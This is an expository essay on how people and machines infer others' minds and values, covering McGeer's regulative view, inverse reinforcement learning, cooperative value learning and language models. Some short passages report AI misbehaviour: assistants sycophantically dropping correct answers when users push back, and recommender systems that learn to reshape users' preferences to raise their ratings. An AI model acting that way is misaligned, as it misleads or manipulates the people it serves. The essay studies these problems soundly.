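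They call it "Mind-space", after a theory of how people recognize faces. According to that theory, we represent a face by where it lies on dimensions such as jaw width, relative to the faces we have seen. This would explain why people are better at telling apart faces from their own ethnic group. In Mind-space, the dimensions are traits such as suspiciousness, forgetfulness and intelligence. An observer estimates where someone lies on these dimensions and uses that estimate, together with the situation, to judge what the person probably thinks.

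If Anne and Walter have each left chocolate in a cupboard, an observer who knows that Walter is very forgetful will be less confident that he will look there than that Anne will. If a bear is chasing Walter, his memory hardly matters, because the situation makes it obvious what he wants. When observers know nothing about a person, they assume that person is like the average person they have met. Someone who grew up among untrustworthy people might therefore expect Sally, in the false-belief task, to suspect Anne of moving her things.

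This kind of learning can also lead people from two groups to misread each other. Suppose that in one town, 90 percent of people who fall silent in an argument are angry and the rest are thinking, while in another town the proportions are reversed. An observer from either town who always assumes the explanation that is most common at home will be right 90 percent of the time there and 10 percent of the time in the other town. These figures are the same whether the towns differ because of upbringing or inherited temperament.

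Mind-space and mindshaping are partly compatible. Conway and colleagues describe what an observer learns about a population, while mindshaping could explain why the population is regular enough to learn about. The two accounts conflict if McGeer means that observers have to take part in a practice to understand it fully. A chess fan, for example, might have watched thousands of games but never played. Watching is enough if she recognizes threats as well as players who have seen as many games, but if the players do better, taking part adds something.

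A researcher could test this by having volunteers watch the members of an unfamiliar community go about their lives. Some of the volunteers, chosen at random, would also practice following the community's norms and have their mistakes corrected. Mind-space gives no reason to expect the practice to help, whereas the regulative view predicts that it will. But practice might help only by making the volunteers more like the community, which would be consistent with simulation theory. So the researcher would also need to test people who already resembled the community in temperament but had never learned its norms. If they did as well after only watching as the volunteers who practiced, likeness would be the better explanation.

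Some evidence suggests that similarity can help people understand each other without shared norms. Schuster and colleagues found that British participants interpreted films better when the film-maker's movements were more like their own, and *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution* reports a similar link. But Schuster and colleagues did not find this link among their Japanese participants.

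Mind-space also leads Conway and colleagues to expect that getting used to a new group will make people slightly worse at reading the group they grew up with. They base this on research with faces, in which experience of another ethnic group slightly reduced people's ability to recognize faces from their own. The regulative view, which treats understanding other people as more like playing a game, gives no obvious reason to expect such a loss, since learning checkers doesn't usually make anyone worse at chess.

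### Why people can predict squirrels

The fleeing squirrel raises the opposite problem for the regulative view, because people can tell why it runs even though it has learned no human norms. This is easy to explain under theory-theory, since people apply the same general principles to squirrels as to each other.

McGeer replies that the squirrel complies with the norms of rationality, though it doesn't regulate itself by them. It can't promise to be braver next time, but an observer can still work out what it ought to believe and do once it hears the dog.

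McGeer adds that people understand squirrels much less well than they understand one another, even though human behavior is more complicated. Her example is Dr. Jones, who darts into her office when she sees a scheming colleague coming to ask for her support at a meeting. To understand why, an observer has to know something about meetings, favors and how hard it is to refuse a colleague to his face.

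The reply works, but it means that shared norms are important only for goals like Dr. Jones's. If an observer can work out a squirrel's goal from its needs and surroundings, she can do the same for a stranger from any culture who runs away from a dog. The reply also makes it hard to accept McGeer's description of autistic people as "fairly incomprehensible" to others, since autistic people also form beliefs from evidence and act on what they want. In Edey and colleagues' experiment, observers' average accuracy was about a quarter lower with autistic people's films than with the others (5.45 points compared with 7.14), which is well short of incomprehension.

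Dr. Jones and the squirrel also differ in ways other than their relation to norms. Most people have spent far more time with colleagues than with squirrels, and colleagues can say what they are thinking. A fairer comparison would involve a biologist who has watched squirrels every day for thirty years. If she could predict them as well as she predicts the people in her department, familiarity would explain most of the difference. If she still understood her colleagues better, even when they said nothing, McGeer would have a stronger case that living by the same norms helps people understand each other.

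## What a machine can infer by watching people

A machine that watches people is in much the same position as the biologist who watches squirrels. It can record what people do thousands of times, but it hasn't grown up under their norms, and nobody has corrected it for breaking them. A value learner is a machine built to infer what people want or value from what they do or say.

The main technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the machine learns to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from a person's behavior the reward function that would explain it. It closely resembles inverse planning, which aims to describe how human observers think, but its purpose is to give a machine a reward function to act on. Engineers often prefer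 inferring rewards to copying behavior, because a machine that copies a person can't outperform them and may fail in situations the person never faced.

To infer reward from behavior, the learner must assume something about how well people pursue what they want. Early versions assumed that people choose the best action available. Many later ones assume that people usually choose good actions and make random mistakes. But many human mistakes are systematic. If a man means to save money but spends it every month, a learner that allows only for random mistakes will eventually infer that he doesn't care about saving.

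### Why behavior can't separate values from rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of watching solves this problem by itself. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward function into behavior and contains the person's skill, biases and confusion. They then assume that the learner can already predict what the person would do in every situation, so it only has to infer what she wants.

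One of their examples is a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, bets as though his is even stronger, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, from the odds, that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the better cards. The two goals are opposites here, but either would explain the call.

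The general result is that any reward function fits any behavior, given a suitable planner. The proof is very short: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behavior in question. Three strange descriptions therefore fit everyone:

- She wants nothing, and would act as she does whatever she wanted.
- She wants only to do exactly what she does at each moment, and succeeds every time.
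- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and fails every time.

When several hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit a person can be used to compute her behavior, so together they can't be much simpler than the behavior itself. The three strange descriptions add only a few instructions to a program for the behavior, so they are close to the minimum length. A realistic description seems to need many more instructions. For example, it has to specify how much an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of her social security number, changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine.

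This last step is a conjecture. The shortest program that reproduces a woman's behavior might work by computing her desires and plans, since her brain presumably does something similar. A realistic description would then be about as simple as the strange ones. But reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a few more instructions, and it produces a description in which she hates everything she seems to love and is terrible at avoiding it. The learner could hardly reject that description for being more complex.

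The theorem also applies if the learner asks the woman what she wants. Her answer is more behavior, and the learner still has to assume something about how her answers relate to her wants.

### Assumptions that people make true

People do judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and can't have been learned from observation alone. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, cover which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. When a cook touches a hot pan and shouts, everyone in the kitchen assumes he didn't want to burn himself.

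The theorem doesn't determine where the assumptions come from. The one about burns could have evolved. But if McGeer is right, people also train one another to fit many of these assumptions, which is partly why the assumptions work. An engineer could then build the same assumptions into a machine, and they would be accurate for anyone with the same training.

This works only if the training changed what people want. If it changed only what they do, a machine using the assumptions will still predict their behavior but will attribute the wrong goals to them, as the passers-by did with the detective at the bus stop. The engineer also has to decide whose assumptions to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. They also cite a study in which people disagreed about which gamble it was rational to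 choose, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

### Tea in company

Suppose Hana orders tea rather than coffee 88 percent of the time when she is with her colleagues, who all drink tea. The odds of tea are about 7.4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2. Let these log-odds be the sum of her own desire for tea, *d*, and the social pull toward it, *s*:

d + s = 2

A negative *d* means that she prefers coffee. When she is alone and the pull is absent, the log-odds are just *d*, and the probability of tea is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Three of the many pairs that fit her behavior at work are:

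| Own desire *d* | Social pull *s* | Tea in company | Tea with no social pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 50% |
| −1 | 3 | 88% | 27% |

A learner that sees Hana only at work can't tell them apart, however many orders it records. Varying the audience helps. If the learner records 100 orders that she makes alone, the share that are tea will usually be within about ten percentage points of the true figure, which is close enough to tell the three apart.

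But this assumes that the pull disappears when she is alone. If a third of it remains, the last pair in the table gives log-odds of −1 + 1 = 0, or 50 percent tea, and the learner will wrongly conclude that she has no preference. A camera might also make people stick to their goals more, as having someone sit behind them with a book did in the restaurant experiments.

Varying the audience cannot separate desire from pull once Hana has internalized the norm. Suppose she started with a desire of −1 and a pull of 3, and after ten years she orders tea 88 percent of the time even when alone. The learner will infer that *d* is 2. That is correct if she has come to like tea better, as Ron came to want the career his father had assumed he wanted. But she may still enjoy coffee more and feel, wherever she goes, that she ought to have tea. Her choices would be the same in either case, because the pull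 no longer depends on the audience. To tell the two cases apart, the learner would need records from before she joined the company, or a comparison with similar people who had never worked among tea drinkers.

### Which part is her value

Even a learner that knew *d* and *s* exactly would have to decide which of them to serve. On McGeer's account, people value what they think they ought to want, which may not be what they want most, so what they do when nobody is looking often doesn't reveal what they value.

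Suppose Hana's doctor has advised her to give up coffee, and she agrees. She orders tea in front of her colleagues because they know about this, but when she is alone she has tea only 27 percent of the time. The coffee she drinks in private is a lapse. A learner that mistook it for her true preference would fill her kitchen with coffee, like a friend who keeps offering cigarettes to a smoker who has asked everyone not to. The smoker made that request to create social pressure against smoking. For people like Hana and the smoker, the behavior shaped by social pressure is closer than their private behavior to what a value learner should learn.

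McGeer's view of self-knowledge also suggests how to interpret lapses. She thinks that when a person says what she wants or believes, she is usually making up her mind, not reporting something she has observed in herself. If she then acts differently, she may only have failed to live up to what she said. The important question is whether she tends to correct herself when other people object. So a learner might find out more from how Hana reacts when someone catches her with a coffee than from how often she drinks one. If she makes excuses or looks ashamed, she probably still holds the value, but if she says she sees nothing wrong with drinking coffee, she may have given the value up.

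In the opposite case, people follow a norm they don't endorse. McGeer accepts that the norms of folk psychology can be unjust, and mentions norms about gender and race. A woman might want to run her department but never apply, because everyone around her disapproves of ambitious women. Her desire and the social pull might be as strong as they are for Hana. But she doesn't think she ought to lack ambition, so by McGeer's definition the norm isn't one of her values, and a learner that mistook it for one would help keep her in her current job.

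The learner therefore needs to know whether a person endorses the social pull, and neither *d* nor *s* contains that information. Seeing someone break the norm doesn't settle it either, because, as McGeer notes, people break moral norms in protest as well as out of weakness. A desire has overcome a strong social pull both when Hana orders a coffee and if the other woman applies for the job, but Hana has given in, while the other woman has finally stood up for herself.

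A harder case is a woman who has learned from childhood to endorse the norm against ambition. By McGeer's definition, the norm seems to count as her value. But McGeer also describes people as arguing over what their norms should be, which suggests a stricter test: whether the woman would still endorse the norm after an open argument about it. If nobody has ever let her have that argument, her behavior won't show whether she would. People's views about their own values can also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of the questions can change the answers.

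### Learners that expect to be taught

A learner can also be wrong about whether people are trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that knows it may walk on pavement but isn't sure about grass. If grass is allowed, someone who is just going home might walk on either, but someone who wants to teach the robot will walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that assumes it is being taught will therefore treat a walk on the pavement as strong evidence that grass is forbidden, which is much too strong a conclusion if the person was only going home.

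Milli and Dragan proved that this mistake is never less costly than the opposite one, as long as the person and the robot benefit from the same outcomes. From best to worst, the possible pairings are:

1. The person teaches, and the robot expects teaching.
2. The person teaches, and the robot doesn't expect it.
3. The person doesn't teach, and the robot doesn't expect it.
4. The person doesn't teach, and the robot expects it.

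Neighboring pairings can tie. The proof assumes that the robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects. A correct expectation therefore can't do worse than a wrong one, so the first pairing ranks above the second and the third above the fourth. The proof also assumes that teaching a robot that doesn't expect to be taught is at least as good as not teaching it, so the second ranks above the third.

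They then tested simulated robots on the colored-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected. Each robot had to work out which of eight possible combinations of safe and dangerous colors a person had in mind. As the proof predicted, a robot that mistakenly expected a person to be teaching did worse than one that failed to expect teaching when it was happening. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than the one that didn't, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

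One reason is that people differ. The teaching model described only 70 percent of the participants whom Ho and colleagues had asked to teach better than the plain model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the robot that expected teaching dropped ten percentage points in accuracy, to 90 percent, while the other robot was hardly affected. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the robot that expected teaching would still have been more accurate than the other. Real people must also have departed from the model in ways that the researchers hadn't identified.

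A more realistic mixed model of people predicted their actions much better but didn't help the robot. Milli and Dragan proved that a model can be better at predicting behavior but worse at inferring what people want. Their proof uses abstract symbols, but the same numbers fit a host serving nine guests, three of whom want tea and six coffee. A third of each group (one tea drinker and two coffee drinkers) politely says "whatever you're having", and the rest ask for the drink they want.

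An accurate model predicts exactly that. A skewed model is correct for the guests who want tea but predicts that two thirds of those who want coffee will be polite. The guests' behavior is four times as probable under the accurate model as under the skewed one. Suppose the host initially thinks any guest is equally likely to want tea or coffee. With the accurate model, he is undecided about every polite guest. With the skewed model, he thinks each polite guest is twice as likely to want coffee as tea, and two out of three of them do. He gives the true wants of all nine guests a probability of 12.5 percent with the accurate model and 14.8 percent with the skewed one.

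The skewed model does better here because one error cancels another. Most of the guests wanted coffee, and if the host had known that from the start, the accurate model would have worked just as well. The example shows that an engineer can't check a value learner just by testing how well it predicts what people do, but it doesn't show that inaccurate models are generally better.

The ranking is more encouraging for mindshaping, because a robot that doesn't expect teaching can still benefit when people make their goals clear, just as Ho and colleagues' human observers benefited. But people mostly make themselves clear to one another, so a machine watching them shouldn't assume that they are doing it for the machine.

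### Routines without goals

When people follow conventions, a machine may be able to predict what they will do without inferring their goals. At a pedestrian crossing, it usually only needs to know that people wait for the green light and then walk. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, built a system called ROTE on this idea. A language model is given a record of what someone has done so far and writes roughly 30 short programs that might produce those actions. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to programs that match the record, and predicts the next action from the weighted set.

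Jha and colleagues wrote ten routines, such as patrolling the walls or carrying green blocks to a corner, for a character in a small grid world with colored blocks. They also asked ten people to act out these routines. In a separate test, agents run by a language model did chores in a simulated house. ROTE had no access to the original routines. The table compares ROTE with a language model that predicted actions directly and with a form of inverse planning that used a language model to suggest possible goals and beliefs. It shows each method's best score with any of three small language models, and the last column shows the score for random guessing.

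| Whose actions | ROTE | Language model alone | Inverse planning | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted characters, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| People acting out the routines, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Artificial agents doing chores, one step ahead | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

ROTE also predicted people's next actions about as well as 25 human observers did. It was better at predicting repetitive routines, such as moving up when possible and otherwise down, but the observers were better at predicting some others, especially those with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. When a scripted character moved to a new grid, the programs from the old grid still predicted its actions better than any rival method, though less accurately than before.

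These results support conventions as a shortcut for prediction, but the participants followed routines because the researchers had asked them to, so the experiment can't show how much of ordinary life is routine. It also doesn't show that goals are a poor basis for prediction, because the inverse planning method scored zero with two of the three language models in every test, which looks more like a technical failure than a fair result.

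Jha and colleagues acknowledge that ROTE predicts only actions. They add that if beliefs are just dispositions to act, predicting what someone will do may be the same as inferring what she believes. Hana's case shows why this doesn't help much with wants. A program that predicts Hana will order tea whenever she is with colleagues would be right 88 percent of the time, but it would contain nothing about whether she likes tea.

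### Conventions as evidence about wants

Conventions can also help an observer work out what people want. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, add them to inverse planning as a cost. In their model, two people who do something together choose an action according to

utility = desire − effort − discomfort

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

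The researchers also estimate a weight for each term from the data. Risk is how much an action, such as biting the same burrito, exposes the two people to each other. Intimacy runs from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the closest, and γ sets how discomfort falls as intimacy rises. The model handles social rules much as older versions handle walls and distances.

Suppose two people have bought a burrito and can either bite it in turns or fetch a knife. For illustration, let γ be 1, the risk of biting 3, and the effort of fetching the knife 1. For a close couple with an intimacy of 0.9, the discomfort of biting is 0.3, so they bite 67 percent of the time. For two colleagues with an intimacy of 0.1, the discomfort is 2.7, and they bite 15 percent of the time. An observer who sees the bite should therefore multiply the odds that the two are a close couple by about 4.3. If the knife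 is farther away and the effort of fetching it is 3, the couple bites 94 percent of the time and the colleagues 57 percent. The bite then multiplies the odds by only 1.6, because the inconvenience of fetching the knife explains much of what the observer saw.

Chen and colleagues tested the model in six preregistered experiments with 1,554 US adults. Participants read stories in which two people shared something, made an effort to share it less intimately, or didn't share it. They rated how much the pair wanted it, how close the pair were, or how much effort the alternative would have taken, before and after learning what the pair did. A language model generated other actions the pair might have taken and scored each option for the formula.

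People's judgments changed as the model predicted. They took sharing as stronger evidence of desire when the relationship was formal, because the pair must have wanted the food enough to tolerate the discomfort. Across conditions, the model's predictions correlated with the average changes in people's ratings at 0.991 for desire for food and 0.987 for relationships. For stories about other acts, such as sharing a bed or confiding a secret, the correlation was 0.988, and it was still 0.977 when the model used weights estimated only from the food stories. A version without discomfort hardly distinguished between relationships, and a version with only discomfort couldn't infer desire. But the researchers adjusted part of the model after seeing its errors, and correlations between averages are usually higher than those for individuals.

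The model provides a possible solution to Hana's problem. If everyone knows that the pull toward tea among her colleagues is 2, an observer can subtract it and infer that her own desire for tea is 0. This uses the convention better than predicting that she will follow it, but it works only if the norm affects her as much as it affects others and she hasn't internalized it.

The experiments also showed that the model's inferences closely matched those of human readers, with a correlation of 0.99. They couldn't measure accuracy, because the couples were fictional and nobody could check what they wanted. The model would therefore share any mistakes the readers made. Chen and colleagues treat each pair as a single planner with a single desire and leave out reluctant and nonconsensual acts, so the model can't represent someone who shares a burrito only because her boss suggested it. It may also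 need different risk scores in cultures where people routinely eat from the same dish.

### Easier to predict, harder to know

Throughout their lives, people make themselves regular enough for one another to interpret, and this regularity also helps a machine that watches them predict their behavior in familiar settings. ROTE works best when behavior is routine, and a self-driving car is safer among drivers who keep to their lanes, wherever they are going.

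But the same regularity can hide what people want. Suppose the pull toward tea is 6. A woman with a desire of 2 will then order tea 99.97 percent of the time, and a woman with a desire of −1, who prefers coffee, will order tea 99.3 percent of the time. On average, the second woman will order coffee less than once in 100 orders. A machine can predict both women's orders almost perfectly and still have very little evidence about how their desires differ. Without that pull, they would order tea 88 and 27 percent of the time, and a few dozen orders would usually be enough to tell them apart.

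A machine can't infer that people want to do something just because they reliably do it. The inference will be correct where shaping has changed people's desires as well as their behavior, so that they have come to want what they regularly do. But the experiments on expectations found mostly modest effects, and those that changed preferences mostly changed weak ones.

In their review for engineers, Ho and Griffiths write that a useful model of human decisions must be accurate and apply to new situations, but that improving one has often meant sacrificing the other. In a competition to predict people's choices between gambles, psychologists' models tended to beat standard machine learning when there were only 90 pairs of gambles to learn from. With more than 10,000 pairs, a neural network beat every existing theory. But Ho and Griffiths warn that a system trained in one area may struggle in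 a related one, because applying its predictions there requires knowing what causes people's decisions.

Suppose Hana's company closes its office, and a value learner starts ordering groceries for her home. Its office records are consistent with her choosing tea at home 88, 50 or 27 percent of the time. Another ten years of those records would make its estimate that she chooses tea 88 percent of the time in company more precise, but wouldn't show which prediction about home is right. The learner could buy both tea and coffee and see which she drinks, and her first few weeks at home would probably be more informative than all the office records. But if Hana is trying to give up coffee, she doesn't want any in the cupboard, and if the learner sees her drink it, it will infer that she wants it there.

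## Machines that people adapt to, and machines trained on human language

A value learner that buys Hana's groceries affects her as well as observing her. Once she realizes that it stocks the cupboard according to what she drinks, she may stop drinking coffee for a few weeks so that it stops buying any. She would be training the machine, and perhaps also herself. The comparison with the biologist fails here because squirrels don't change their behavior to influence what a biologist writes down.

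### Playing differently to train a machine

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their behavior to teach a machine. The studies used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often reject offers of less than about 30 percent of the sum.

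*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes two such experiments. In the first, 213 players responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. As far as the players knew, half the offers came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told about half the players that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These players rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the others did, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. The two groups responded similarly to higher offers.

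The players may have rejected unfair offers out of self-interest, since an AI that had learned to be fair would make them better offers later. So the second experiment, with 335 people, included a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would meet. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than players who weren't training an AI, by roughly two thirds of a standard deviation. But acting on principle took little money, since rejecting an unfair offer cost a player at most 15 cents.

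In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) gave people a reason to teach the opposite lesson. This time the AI would learn how to respond to offers, so anyone who expected to make it offers later would profit by teaching it to accept unfair ones. Participants still rejected unfair offers.

The most important result for mindshaping is that people who had trained an AI in the 2024 studies kept playing the same way when they were invited back and told their choices would no longer train one. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behavior had become a habit. If the players had only been signaling, they should have stopped once nobody was there to receive the signal, so they seem to have changed themselves a little. But some may have remembered their earlier answers and wanted to be consistent.

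A value learner that assumed these rejections reflected the players' usual preferences would overestimate how much people usually mind an unfair offer. Treiman and colleagues see this as a problem for any AI that tries to learn people's preferences without bias. But the players may have considered the stricter standard right and their usual tolerance a lapse, like Hana's coffee. On McGeer's account, their behavior as teachers would then be the better guide to what they value.

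### Presenting oneself to a machine

People also adapt to machines that judge them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants and found that people describe themselves as more analytical when they think an AI will assess them. In one study, participants described how they approach tasks, and their answers gave a score from 1 to 7:

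| Who would assess them | Average analytical score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.42 |
| A person | 5.60 |
| An AI | 5.85 |

Participants also adjusted their answers for a human assessor, but less than half as much. The difference could affect who gets a job. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, then 27 percent of the participants would qualify under AI assessment but not under human assessment.

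Participants were adapting to what they imagined an AI would want. In another study, Goergen and colleagues had people rank eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, to earn a place in a real pool of research participants. People ranked the analytical attributes higher for an algorithm than for a person. But when the researchers first asked them to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, they ranked the analytical attributes lower for the algorithm than for a person. Unlike people in the expectancy experiments, who changed to fit what an observer believed about them, these participants changed to fit their own beliefs about the observer, which could be quite wrong.

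The effects on the rankings were small. All the studies measured how people presented themselves, and none showed that anyone became more analytical. An AI that took the answers literally would therefore misjudge people, much as the passers-by misjudged the detective at the bus stop.

Telling people what an AI assesses may make them exaggerate less. University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes a study by Akshat Lakhiwal and colleagues in which hundreds of job seekers recorded video interviews. Those who knew that an AI would rate them exaggerated more. The AI scored them as highly as candidates who described the same qualifications honestly, whereas human evaluators generally marked them down. When the researchers told candidates what the AI would assess, such as facial expressions and particular keywords, those candidates were as authentic as the ones who expected a human evaluator.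 The candidates who exaggerated seem to have done so partly because they didn't know how the AI would interpret their behavior, whereas a diner knows how a waiter will interpret a raised hand because both learned the same custom.

People may also take less care when a machine judges their work. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures, with a bonus of $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30 percent. Half expected ChatGPT to judge their captions, and half expected a graduate student. Those who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, compared with 229) in less time. Among captions of the same length, theirs were worse by 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation, whether people or an AI graded them. These participants were also about twice as likely to paste in text from elsewhere. Almog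 and colleagues ranked captions only against others with the same kind of judge, so expecting an AI to be lenient gave participants no reason to try less hard.

### A machine built as a partner

Engineers can also design a machine to take part in the teaching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a person and a robot as partners in a game. Both try to maximize the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Both therefore do better if she chooses actions that show what she wants and the robot learns from them.

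Stuart Russell, who helped develop the theory, gives an example in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The values Harriet places on a paperclip and a staple add up to a dollar, but the robot doesn't know the split. Harriet first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches her, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose a paperclip is worth 53 cents to her. If she were alone, she would make two, worth $1.06, rather than one of each, worth $1. But the robot would take two paperclips as a sign that she much prefers them and make 90 more, worth $47.70. If she made one of each, it would make 50 more of each, worth $50. So she should give up 6 cents to show the robot that she has no strong preference. She should make two paperclips only if 92 of them are worth more to her than 51 of each, which requires a paperclip to be worth more than about 55.4 cents.

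The best way to act alone is therefore not always the best way to teach. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac and colleagues, 2017) models the person more realistically, using psychologists' theories of how people choose and how they interpret each other. In this model, the human teaches and the robot expects to be taught. This is the best of Milli and Dragan's four pairings if people really do teach, but a risky assumption if they don't.

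For years, researchers could solve these games only in very simple settings. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, applied the approach to building houses in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant had to infer which of more than 10^400 possible structures a person wanted. The assistant used a neural network to predict the person's actions and rewards, and used those predictions to plan its own actions. With its help, people needed fewer actions to finish their buildings.

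In these models a person teaches and the learner knows it, which is one part of the human practice, but they leave out most of what McGeer describes. The model defines Harriet's reward function as correct from the start, so she can't be wrong about what she wants, and the robot has no grounds for objecting to it. If she makes two paperclips by mistake and says she was distracted, the robot could treat her words as further evidence about her reward function. But someone who makes an excuse is also asking the listener not to hold a lapse against them, and the robot wasn't holding anything against Harriet. She and the robot also can't argue about whether anyone ought to want so many paperclips. When McGeer's chess players meet an unintelligible move, either player may need correcting, but in these models only the robot learns.

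### Language models and the shared norms

Language models learn from a huge amount of text in which people explain, excuse and criticize what they and others do. To predict what Leo will say when Mia orders a steak, a model has to pick up, in some form, the norm that people should stand by what they say. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, which is a kind of correction. If a chess fan had read every annotated game ever published and then practiced with a coach, we would expect the fan to know how the game is played. Language models' training likewise gives us reason to think they have acquired the shared norms, and it makes them very different from a camera in Hana's office.

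The argument against this is that language models have acquired only a record of the norms. Their training text contains the norms of many communities, and a model can write lines for an indignant guest as easily as for an offended host. Knowing what people say when someone breaks a promise is also different from being bound by a promise. A person who breaks promises loses friends and has to live with what others think of her, while a model that makes a promise to a user in one conversation may have no memory of it in the next.

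*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) narrows the question to whether language models have beliefs and desires. It divides this into whether they have internal representations of the world and whether they have dispositions to act, and argues that their behavior in games suggests the kind of planning that beliefs and desires require. But a squirrel could meet both conditions, whereas McGeer's account also requires a participant to regulate itself by the norms and hold others to them.

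Early assistants did badly on the second part. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that leading assistants of the time often gave up correct answers when a user questioned them. A chess player who agrees that rooks can move diagonally as soon as an opponent insists on it doesn't help keep the game intelligible. Developers can reduce this fault through training, though, so it doesn't show that a language model could never take part.

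Experiments with games give mixed evidence about whether people accept language models as participants. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 people played games in which players could talk first and each could gain by exploiting the other. The researchers gave the AI agents selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents got as much cooperation from people as human players did. They sometimes broke their promises, as human players did, but still established cooperation as a norm. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, however, people playing with an AI made choices that reduced the payoffs in all five games tested.

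### How closely models' interpretations match people's

Whatever the models' status, their interpretations match people's well. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared several models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognizing false beliefs and indirect requests, such as a remark about the heat from someone who wants a window open, but it was worse at detecting faux pas. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for the people in the original studies. Models have improved a great deal since, so these results probably understate the abilities of current ones.

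Such tests mostly involve invented characters, so researchers have to score the answers against what people or experts consider correct. In *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) found that in some conditions, models predicted the most common human answer better than the average person did. That result is impressive, but models could predict a community's most common interpretation this well even if it were wrong, as it was when the twenty colleagues misjudged the accountant.

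A model that has learned to interpret people from their own writing also gives a poor second opinion. When the two careful tutors at the medical school agreed, they were right for 81 of 82 students, because they had judged from independent evidence. If one had copied the other, their agreement would have added nothing. A model is likely to share any mistake that its readers have in common with the people who wrote its training data, even though it isn't a perfect copy of any one observer.

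### Machines that make their own predictions come true

A machine can look accurate because people have changed to fit its predictions. Suppose a company's software predicts whether each of 200 new employees wants to become a manager or a technical specialist, and is right about 120 of them. The company sends everyone on courses that match the predictions. By the end of the year, half of the 80 people it was wrong about want the career it predicted, so it now seems to be right about 160, or 80 percent. A rival program was right about 140 from the start, but nobody acted on its predictions, so it still scores 70 percent, and an employer who compares the two at the end of the year will buy the one that was worse at predicting what employees originally wanted.

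This repeats the careless tutors' success, but the software could do it in thousands of companies at once. If the developers then train the next version on the end-of-year records, it will learn from goals that the last version helped to create. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes the general problem that a deployed system receives data "shaped by responses to its own presence". For example, students who study with an AI tutor may change how they learn, so the tutor teaches students who differ from those its designers had in mind.

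*Mental AI* (2026) applies the point to machines that infer people's mental states. People may agree more with such a machine after it has guided a decision because it was right, because it changed them, or because it changed how they describe themselves. The machine may also have affected what evidence people collected. An employer using such software could separate some of these explanations by keeping the predictions about a random fifth of its employees secret. If the software is right about 60 percent of that group and 80 percent of the rest, shaping accounts for the difference.

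Nobody has to intend this kind of influence, because ordinary training can reward it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) studies machines whose actions change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. In the usual model, the machine maximizes the sum of the rewards R(s, a) over time, where s is the situation and a is the action. In the paper's model, the reward also depends on the person's current preferences, θ, and the machine's actions affect the next θ.

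Suppose Hana rates jazz 6 out of 10 and a background playlist 4. If her music app plays only the playlist, her rating of it rises by one point a month until it reaches 9. An app that maximizes her ratings over one month will play jazz. An app that maximizes them over a year will play the playlist, because its monthly ratings would total 93, compared with 72 for jazz. If her tastes had stayed the same, the playlist's total would have been only 48.

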